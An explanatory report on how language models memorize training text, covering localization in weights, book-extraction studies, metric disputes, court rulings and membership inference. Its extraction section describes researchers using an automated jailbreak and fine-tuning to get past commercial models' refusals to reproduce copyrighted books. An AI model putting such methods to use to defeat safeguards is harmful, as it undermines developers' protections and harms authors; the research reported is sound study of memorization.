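# Extracting Memorized Text from Neural Networks and Locating It in Their Weights

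## What it means for a network to have memorized a sequence

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large collection of text, to predict how a text continues. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, common facts, and the usual layout of a recipe or a contract. But it learns some passages so exactly that it can output them word for word. Researchers call this memorization. They study it by prompting the model and comparing its output with known text, or by looking inside the network for the parts that produce the passage.

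In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few characters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Meta has published this model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model continued the text a few dozen words at a time, with each new stretch added to the prompt for the next, and before long the prompt held only the model's own output. This produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a score of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers inserted the next chapter's heading. Closed commercial models reproduce books too, although *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found very large differences between them.

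Two questions follow from such a result. Does the model hold this text? And where, among its 70 billion weights?

### Tokens, loss and decoding

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "Mr. and Mrs. D" is six tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text.

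The loss measures how far the model is from doing this perfectly. Researchers usually split a text into a prefix *p*, the opening that they give to the model, and a suffix *s*, the continuation on which they test it. For a suffix of *T* tokens, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, write the loss as

$$\ell(p,s) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(s_t \mid p, s_{<t})$$

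where $s_{<t}$ stands for the suffix tokens before position *t*. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. If it gives each of them 90%, the loss is about 0.105.

To generate text, a program picks one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Beam search, which produced the *Harry Potter* copy, tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one it has found. Whether a model can reproduce a text therefore depends partly on the decoding method. For example, if every correct token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, while sampling reproduces it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, which is one attempt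 in 200.

A low loss does not guarantee reproduction either, because the formula conditions each prediction on the true preceding tokens, even where the model would have written something else. In free generation, one early error can lead to more errors in the tokens that follow. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, screened the training data of OLMo-7B, whose weights and training corpus are public. They found 6,831 candidate passages when they supplied the true preceding tokens, but only 634 passed when the model had to generate 20 tokens from the prefix alone. Part of that drop comes from a stricter similarity threshold in the second test, but the two measurements are clearly not interchangeable.

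### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first uses a table of embeddings to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in OLMo-7B). This vector starts a running state, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers (32 in OLMo-7B). Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the running state. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the running state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

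A feed-forward block consists of many small units called neurons; OLMo-7B has 11,008 in each layer and 352,256 altogether. Each neuron does two things. It computes a single number from the running state, its activation, and it adds its own fixed output vector to the running state, scaled by that activation. Leaving out a constant term that some models include, the block's output is a plain sum:

$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

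Here **h** is the input to the block, *m* is the number of neurons, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its output vector. The activations depend on the input, whereas the output vectors are part of the weights.

A toy case shows how the sum works. Suppose that the running state has only two numbers, the first of which raises the score of the token "new" and the second that of "single". A block has three neurons with output vectors (0, 2), (1, 2) and (3, −1). The prompt is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a", and it produces activations of 1.5, 1 and 0. The block adds

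$$1.5\,(0,2) + 1\,(1,2) + 0\,(3,-1) = (1,5)$$

and "single" beats "new" by 5 to 1. The third neuron would favor "new", but it is inactive here and contributes nothing. Now switch off the first neuron by setting its activation to zero, an intervention known as ablation. The sum falls to (1, 2), and "single" still wins. A neuron can thus contribute to a memorized token even though the output survives without it.

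The same formula also looks like a lookup table, which is why researchers began to treat feed-forward blocks as memories. Each neuron's vector of input weights acts as a key, and the neuron's activation is higher the better the running state matches that key. The output vector is the value that the lookup returns. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) noted that these blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and examined what the keys match. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every neuron's prefixes. One neuron's top examples all ended in the word "substitutes"; another's ended partway through a range of times. In the upper layers, a neuron's output vector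 favored the token that came next in its top example in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% by chance.

Those results support the idea of a memory for patterns, but they don't show a memory for whole passages. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of their examples, the block's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents lookup as one way to understand the block. But if these blocks do store a novel's text, we should expect it to come from the combined contributions of many neurons.

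### Membership, reproduction and storage

Discussions of memorization often conflate three claims: that a text was in the training set (membership), that the model can output it (reproduction), and that identifiable components of the model hold it (storage, in the sense relevant to work on a model's internals). In this report, a memorized sequence is a training text whose continuation the model reproduces, exactly or nearly, when given its opening. This definition requires membership and reproduction but not storage.

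A model usually cannot reproduce a text it was trained on. Llama 3.1 70B trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that includes both *Harry Potter* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues slid a window along each book and computed the model's probability of generating each 50-token stretch from the 50 tokens before it. Stretches with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter* and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*. However, failure to reproduce a text shows only that the prompts tried did not work. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage at a lower probability threshold rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the model was given the preceding 800 tokens instead of 50.

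A model can reproduce a sequence verbatim even if no exact copy of it was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, prompted each with the first 25 tokens of its training documents, and collected the 50-token openings for which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of the completed sequences from the training data and trained a new model on what remained. Across model sizes, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

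Liu and colleagues searched the training data for close relatives of some randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates for all of them. Boilerplate is a likely source of near-duplicates because it circulates in many slightly different versions, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that licenses were especially common among the documents a model could complete. When Liu and colleagues deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, about 1% of the sequences survived, and these were increasingly patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as "the text" being in the data. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them a little further) on many corrupted copies of a recent post, with about half of the tokens in each copy replaced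 at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then completed the original, which it had never seen intact.

Reproduction without identifiable storage is the most contested of these cases. If a model outputs a whole novel from six tokens, the text must in some sense be in its weights, but that does not mean anyone can identify a set of components that stores it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained two copies of a model from the same checkpoint on nearly identical data, adding a set of new texts to only one copy's data. That copy memorized many of them. The other copy, which had never seen the texts, still predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly from the tokens before them, because ordinary knowledge of language was enough to predict those tokens.

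For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal states from the memorizing model into the other model, one location at a time. This could make the second model produce the next token or two of the text, but almost never four in a row. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model rebuilds a memorized text token by token, largely with general-purpose machinery, and they dispute the view that specific weights hold it. However, they write that a few of the lower layers, which differed markedly between the two models, probably do store memorized information, and they ran the copying experiment on a small model, with 160 million parameters.

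Work on attention supports the same conclusion. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing attention heads cut the reproduction of memorized text by 44% to 94%, and that this held for different selections of heads, so no single selection seems to be where the text is stored.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a component stores a text because the model needs that component to reproduce it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports ablating a single attention head in a model's lowest layer. Afterwards, only 5 of 64 memorized sequences that occur many times in the training data remained extractable, and only 1 of those that occur a few times. One head is unlikely to contain all these texts. More plausibly, it does some early processing that the model relies on to reproduce any of them.

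### Localization starts from a known text

Localization is the attempt to identify the parts of a network responsible for producing a given memorized sequence. The word "given" carries more weight than it may seem to. Chang and colleagues define a localization method by its inputs: a model, a memorized sequence and a percentage *k*. The output is the *k*% of neurons in each layer that matter most for that sequence. To rank the neurons, the method assigns each one an attribution score. The most direct version switches off one neuron at a time and records the change in loss:

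$$A(i) = \ell_{\text{without neuron } i}(p,s) - \ell(p,s)$$

Computing this score requires *s*, the text being located. The editing method of Hakimi and colleagues also requires a prefix and a continuation that the model is known to reproduce.

Most localization methods thus find where a network stores a text already known to be memorized. They cannot produce a list of memorized texts from the weights alone, so the texts must first be obtained from the training data or the model's own output. The procedure of Geva and colleagues starts with a neuron and finds the texts that activate it, but it has to search the training set to do so, and it yields a pattern such as a final word or a topic.

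### Why it matters

Privacy was an early concern. In 2021, researchers showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could output private contact details verbatim. Chang and colleagues collected 105 memorized sequences from its largest version, and several contain contact information, including a journalist's email address. The harm to the person concerned comes from the reproduction itself, regardless of which neurons are involved.

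Cooper and colleagues distinguish three questions before US courts: whether training on a protected work is lawful, whether the model's outputs infringe, and whether the model is itself a copy. They argue that a model that has memorized a substantial part of a book may be an infringing copy even if there is no practical way to extract the text, and that a court could in principle order the model destroyed. This argument requires the text to be somewhere in the weights, but doesn't require anyone to locate it.

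Location does have practical value for deletion. If a handful of neurons held one person's data and nothing else, a developer could remove them without retraining the model. So far, the neurons that localization methods find tend to serve other memorized sequences as well, and removing them often fails to erase even the target sequence. When Hakimi and colleagues zeroed the few neurons their method had selected for each passage, the model still reproduced 87% of the 634 passages in at least one of 21 attempts.

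## Extraction: making a model reproduce its training text

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. It requires no access to the weights, so researchers rely on it to study memorization in commercial chatbots. How much text researchers count as extracted depends on the prompt, the decoding method, the number of attempts and the definition of a match. Much of the disagreement in this field is about that definition.

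### What counts as extracted

The standard test, as *Extracting books from production language models* describes it, takes 100 tokens of known training text and splits them into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each. The model receives the prefix, and extraction succeeds if it generates the suffix word for word. More generally, a sequence is *k*-extractable if *k* tokens of the training text are enough to make the model produce the next stretch exactly under greedy decoding. This requires the correct token to be the most probable one at every position:

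$$s_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid p, s_{<t}) \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T$$

where *v* ranges over the vocabulary. A single wrong token fails the test.

Near-verbatim matching allows small differences between the model's output and the training text. For a short suffix, researchers usually allow a small edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A passage still counts if the model changes a comma or a spelling. This tolerance is even more necessary for book-length outputs, which almost always contain small errors.

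Both definitions judge a single output, but chatbots usually sample their tokens, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed probabilistic extraction, which asks how likely a suffix is to appear at least once in a given number of samples. The probability *q* that one sample reproduces the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which also follows from the loss ℓ:

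$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid p, s_{<t}) = e^{-T\,\ell(p,s)}$$

The probability that the suffix appears at least once in *n* independent samples is then

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each sample has probability *q* = 0.01 of producing the suffix, the suffix appears at least once in 100 samples with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 299 samples, the probability is 95%.

Greedy decoding may never produce the same suffix. For example, a model might give the correct token a probability of 93% at 49 of the 50 positions, but at the remaining position give it 40% and a rival token 50%. The whole suffix then has a probability of about 1%, so repeated sampling will eventually produce it, but greedy decoding will pick the rival token every time. Greedy decoding can also find suffixes that sampling misses, as the earlier example of a 50-token suffix showed.

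Anyone with the weights can calculate *q* without generating any text. This let Cooper and colleagues apply a 1% threshold to every stretch of *Harry Potter*. With a closed model, researchers usually have to generate text and examine the output.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

Extraction research on large language models began with GPT-2. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated many samples from it, picked out those that looked memorized, and confirmed that hundreds contained verbatim training text. A follow-up study formally defined extractable text and measured what makes memorization more likely. Larger models reproduced more of their training data than smaller ones. Models also reproduced frequently repeated passages more often than rare ones, and a longer prefix extracted text that a shorter one missed, as with *Beloved*.

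Commercial chatbots are harder targets than GPT-2. Developers train them to hold a conversation, so they rarely just continue a passage. As a result, the standard test tends to fail even when they have memorized the text. They may also refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, and some services filter their output. Users normally can't see the token probabilities or choose the decoding method.

*Extracting books from production language models* reports attempts in August and September 2025 to extract thirteen books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books are under copyright in the United States, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain. Most of the thirteen were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so they are not a representative sample of these models' training data.

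The researchers gave each model a truncated passage from the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini and Grok complied. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated jailbreak that tried many variations of the request until one worked. If a single run of matching words covered at least 60% of the expected continuation, they tried to extract the rest of the book by asking the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times. They supplied no text from the book beyond the opening.

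To score the result, they used near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact blocks. A program finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by at most two mismatched words and discards any block with fewer than 20 matching words. It then joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only those with at least 100 matching words.

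For example, suppose a 1,000-word text and an output share runs of 60 and 55 words, with four mismatched words between them, and another run of 80 words elsewhere. The second pass joins the first two runs, and their 115 matching words count. The 80-word run has no nearby run to join, so it doesn't count. The score is 11.5%, although 195 words match. The researchers accepted this undercounting to exclude chance overlaps.

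For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the most successful settings they found produced these results:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Jailbreak used | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

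Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less of a book, but that can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced came to about 3,700 words. Extraction failed at the first stage on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, and for a control novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs.

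The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking. They tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report a single run, so Claude's high score doesn't show that it memorized more than the others. The results also describe particular versions of services that keep changing. When the researchers retested in December 2025, after giving the companies 90 days' notice, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

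The researchers call their figures a loose lower bound on memorization, partly because the scoring ignores passages that come out in the wrong order or in pieces that are too short. The bigger reason is that most runs started from the opening of the book and could not return to the text once the output drifted from it, which often happened within the first chapter. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter of the books and retried after refusals, they extracted more text from the model. It sometimes rejected a request and later fulfilled an identical one.

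None of the four companies discloses its training data in enough detail to confirm that these books were in it, so the researchers infer their presence from the models' output. A model that continues a novel almost exactly for thousands of words, given only the opening, must have been trained on that text or something very close to it.

### Fine-tuning that surfaces earlier memories

Fine-tuning is another way to get around a chatbot's refusals. Several companies let customers train a commercial model further on their own examples, which can make it less likely to refuse. Researchers had already used fine-tuning to extract pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. In March 2026, a study applied the method to books and reported extracting much more text.

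Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, split books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a detailed plot summary of each. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original text. They tested the models on summaries of 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, sampling 100 outputs per excerpt. For 30 of the books, they used models fine-tuned on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they used models fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

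Their main measure, book memorization coverage, is the percentage of a book's words that fall within a matching run of five or more words. The program compares every output with the entire book and pools the matches from all samples. It removes five-word stretches that also appear in the prompt, because the summaries often repeat phrases from the book.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.36% on the 81 books, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35.24% for books by the same author and 48.54% for books by other authors, about 4.8 and 6.6 times the baseline. These multiples are rough because the baseline covers only GPT-4o. For one book, Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, GPT-4o's coverage reached 91.9%, and the longest verbatim run in the study exceeded 460 words.

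Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that training on Murakami brings out Gaiman's text because fine-tuning on real books reactivates text the model memorized in its original training. To test this, they tried to extract *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on other data. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels led to about as much extraction as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories led to much less. The models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in their original training, unlike the machine-written stories.

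A separate experiment used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has released in both original and instruction-tuned versions. The original reached 92.0% coverage, with runs of up to 2,680 words. Instruction tuning reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5% across the books tested, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. This is good evidence that instruction tuning had hidden a large amount of memorized text without removing it. The original model's long runs show that it had memorized the text, even if short matches are not counted.

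### The dispute over short matches

A. Feder Cooper (2026) objects to the study's headline numbers in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper co-wrote both of the book-extraction studies discussed above and published this critique in September 2026, after litigants had asked about using *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence.

Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can surface text from earlier training, and thinks it could plausibly reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization in leading models. Cooper also accepts that the runs of hundreds of words are real extraction, but objects to the coverage percentages because readers can easily mistake them for the share of a book that a model has memorized.

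Cooper considers five words too few to distinguish memorization from coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Suppose a model has never seen a book but, given the plot, would guess each correct token with a probability of 50%. A five-word phrase is about seven tokens, so one attempt reproduces it with probability 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. The sampling formula gives the phrase about a 54% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. For a 50-token passage, that chance is about one in 11 trillion. Pooling 100 samples per excerpt therefore counts many short coincidences as coverage, but long passages remain very unlikely to match by chance.

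Cooper found that 24 of 243 pairings of a book with a model had reported coverage of 20% to 51% but no run of more than 20 words from the excerpt the prompt summarized. A different version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* from the one Cooper quotes breaks coverage down by run length. In the tests on other authors, runs of five to nine words make up 76.6% of the covered words, while runs of at least 20 words make up 11.7% and runs of at least 50 make up 5.6%. Average coverage was 48.54%, so those shares suggest that a 37-word minimum would reduce coverage to roughly 3% to 6% of the text. *Coraline* is an exception, since runs of over 50 words cover 68.9% of it in GPT-4o's output.

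A second problem is that a capable model could reconstruct some of the author's wording from the summary in the prompt. Each summary is about half as long as the excerpt and keeps its names and the order of its events. Removing five-word overlaps doesn't prevent reconstruction, because the words may be scattered across the summary. For instance, if a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized any book.

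Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues partly answer this. Across more than 73,000 pairings of an excerpt with a model, they found almost no correlation between a summary's similarity to its excerpt and the length of the longest verbatim run. Also, 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt summarized, so the summary can hardly have supplied them. But both results concern the longest runs, which Cooper doesn't attribute to leakage, and provide little evidence about the short runs that make up most of the coverage.

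Cooper wanted a negative control that applied the full procedure, including the summaries, to books published after the models' training. Any coverage of such a book would have to be a false positive. The version of the study with the length breakdown has a related control, which compares books with outputs that the fine-tuned models wrote for unrelated books. It found average coverage of 11.10%, higher than the 7.36% baseline. Relative to the 11.10% figure, the increases are about 3.2-fold for books by the same author and 4.4-fold for books by others. This control accounts for stock phrases but can't detect leakage from the summaries, because the prompts did not summarize the book being scored.

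Cooper and Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues also disagree about what the results mean for the book market. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the extracted text could substitute for the originals. Cooper points out that creating the prompts and putting the scattered matches in order both require a copy of the book, and estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. The study didn't report its costs. Cooper is clearly right on this point, at least for the procedure as the researchers ran it.

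The main way to distinguish text memorized in earlier training from text learned during fine-tuning is to keep the test book out of the fine-tuning data. If the model then reproduces a long passage from that book, the passage must come from earlier training. Fine-tuning on another author's books also reduces the risk that the model has merely learned the target author's style. Researchers must still rule out false positives, because fine-tuning on novels might make a model better at turning a summary into literary prose, which would increase the number of short matches even if the model had no memory of the book.

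The experiment with machine-written stories can't settle this because it changes the fine-tuning data. The missing control would change whether the model had seen the test book. According to Cooper, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4% after fine-tuning on those stories, but its longest run stayed at 18 words. This looks more like a change in writing style than recovered memory.

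### Why success and failure carry different weight

A long, distinctive, verbatim output is strong evidence that the text is in the weights in some form. Researchers can check the few other explanations. The text might have been in the prompt, the chatbot might have found it through a web search, or the text might be so regular that any good model could continue it, like a list of Roman numerals. Once they rule these out, chance can't plausibly explain 50 matching tokens, let alone 6,000 words.

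Extraction can fail for many reasons. The model may refuse, or a filter may block the answer. Gemini, for instance, sometimes returned an empty response with a notice identifying the book it would have reproduced. The prefix may be too short or taken from the wrong place. The number of samples may also be too small. If a suffix has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample, 100 samples will miss it 99% of the time.

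Extracting a passage is much stronger evidence that the model memorized it than failing to extract it is evidence that the model didn't. Suppose a procedure extracts 20% of the passages a model has memorized and practically never outputs one that it hasn't. If a passage has a 50% chance of being memorized, a success raises that chance to nearly 100%, while a failure lowers it only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44%. Failure is more informative after a more thorough attempt. With open weights, it is possible to compute the exact probability that the model will produce the passage from a given prefix, but some other prefix might still work. Similarly, a sequence that stops appearing after someone edits the model may reappear with other prompts or decoding methods.

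This is why an extraction rate is normally a lower bound on memorization. But if the count includes false positives, it can exceed the true amount, which is the core of Cooper's complaint about coverage.

### From outputs to copies in court

Courts have begun to consider the same inference. Two US rulings in 2025 found that training a language model can be fair use. *Extracting books from production language models* reports that both rulings noted the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output their works in substantial form. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether a trained model is itself a copy, and reached opposite results on different facts.

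Whether a model contains copies of its training text matters in practice because copyright is territorial. If a company trains a model abroad, a court at home may have no power to rule on the copying done there. But if the model itself contains copies, offering it at home could be a separate infringement.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a German organization that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The Regional Court Munich I decided largely in its favor on 11 November, in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. Its answers changed the lyrics in places, but they were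 still clearly recognizable.

The court concluded from this that the models had memorized the lyrics, and ruled out chance because the texts were long and complex. OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this with a riddle of thirteen small tasks whose answers spelled out lines from two of the songs. The court found that the riddle supported GEMA's case, because getting the lines that way required steering the model word by word, whereas GEMA had only asked for the lyrics.

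Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The LG München I held that the models' parameters meet this definition, even if they contain only probabilities. It compared them to an MP3 file, which is legally a copy although compression discards part of the recording, and to a type of JPEG file in which the information about an image is scattered. OpenAI objected that nobody had identified a distinct set of data in the model that corresponded to the lyrics. The court considered this unnecessary because the model could reproduce the lyrics, and said it could leave open how memorization works in detail. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers copies made to prepare training data but not those that remain in the model.

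By this reasoning, localization is legally irrelevant. A court would reach the same result whether a few neurons stored a song or the model rebuilt it with mostly general-purpose mechanisms, as Huang and colleagues propose for memorized text in general. That seems a sensible reading of the evidence from outputs, although the MP3 comparison is imperfect because a model's output depends on the prompt and the decoding method, while a player recovers the recording from the file in a fixed way.

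The London judgment came a week earlier, on 4 November, and concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Smith (2025) decided a narrower question in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, the picture agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about training because the claim lacked a sufficient link to the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. The remaining claim was that Stability had committed secondary infringement by importing or dealing in an "article" that was an "infringing copy".

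The judge accepted that an article can be something intangible, such as a model, but held that this one was not an infringing copy. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the central finding that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". Training on the images had altered the weights, but in the judge's view the weights were purely the product of learned patterns and features. Copying during the model's development was not enough to make the model an infringing copy.

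Expert evidence about size supported the finding. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes a calculation that compares about 220 terabytes of training images with 3.44 gigabytes of weights. The data are roughly 64,000 times larger than the weights, so the model can't have stored all of the images, but this doesn't rule out that it stored some. The same comparison for a language model wouldn't show whether it can recite nine songs.

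The two rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court inferred that the model contained copies of the disputed works because its outputs matched them. In London, the claim about outputs was no longer part of the case, and the judge found that the model stored none of the works. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that evidence of copies in the weights might have changed the London result. The courts still differ in how they describe a trained model. The Munich court considered it immaterial whether a model is described as storing a text or reflecting learned patterns, as long as the model outputs the text.

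Both cases have gone to appeal. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an online case summary, lists the German one as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges had pointed to a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice that could clarify the law. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice has since suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. That opinion concerns outputs, which alone would not settle whether the weights are a copy.

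In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model is a new question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The appeal was due to reach the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

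## Membership tests, and what access to the weights adds

In the Munich case, both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. Usually nobody outside the company knows whether a text was included, and the model may never output it. Researchers then use a membership test, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training set. Most papers call it a membership inference attack, because an outsider could use it to learn, for example, that a hospital trained a model on a particular patient's record. A positive result is weaker evidence than extraction, but the test also works on texts that the model can't reproduce. Researchers have argued for years about whether access to the weights improves such a test or the outputs already provide all the useful information.

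### Comparing two hypotheses

A membership test compares two hypotheses about a text *z*: that the developer trained the model on data including *z*, or on similar data without it. The tester computes a score from the model and asks how much more likely that score is under one hypothesis than under the other:

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid z \text{ is a member})}{P(\text{score} \mid z \text{ is not a member})}$$

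The simplest score is the loss. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so the tester sets a threshold and classifies every text with a lower loss as a member of the training set. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) points out that this produces many false positives because some texts are easy for any model to predict. For example, a list of the months has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The test can also miss members, since an obscure poem may have a high loss even after training.

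Reference models correct for this. They resemble the target model, but the tester knows what they trained on. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) use the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest tests of this kind. They train many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of the models have trained on any given text. The two groups' losses on that text show what loss to expect from the target model if it trained on the text and if it didn't.

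Suppose that the poem has an average loss of 2.9 in models that didn't train on it and 2.7 in models that did, and that the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.72, the likelihood ratio is about 5 to 1 in favor of membership. For the list of months, the averages might be 1.20 and 1.15, with the same spread. A loss of 1.20 then gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is slight evidence against membership. A test that used a single loss threshold for both texts would rank the list as more likely to be a member, because its loss is lower.

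A membership test's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. A looser threshold raises both. The AUC, or area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second, summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

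A test with a high AUC can still be weak at the low false positive rates that an accusation usually requires. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 1% or 0.1%. For one model, Ilić and colleagues report a test with an AUC of 0.98 that found 66.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 14.0% at 0.1%.

### Tests that detect the date instead

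Training even one reference model for a large language model is usually too expensive. Outsiders also rarely know which texts a model did not train on, so many researchers took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Hayes and colleagues list several studies that reported AUCs of around 0.8 with such data.

This comparison is flawed because newer texts differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. They mention new people, products and events, which a test can use to separate the groups. The same problem arises if the groups differ in topic or source. One check is a blind baseline, a classifier that uses only the texts and not the model. If it separates the groups as well as the membership test does, the test's score is not evidence that the model trained on any of the texts. In more carefully controlled comparisons, such as those in *Do Membership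 Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), the tests often barely beat random guessing.

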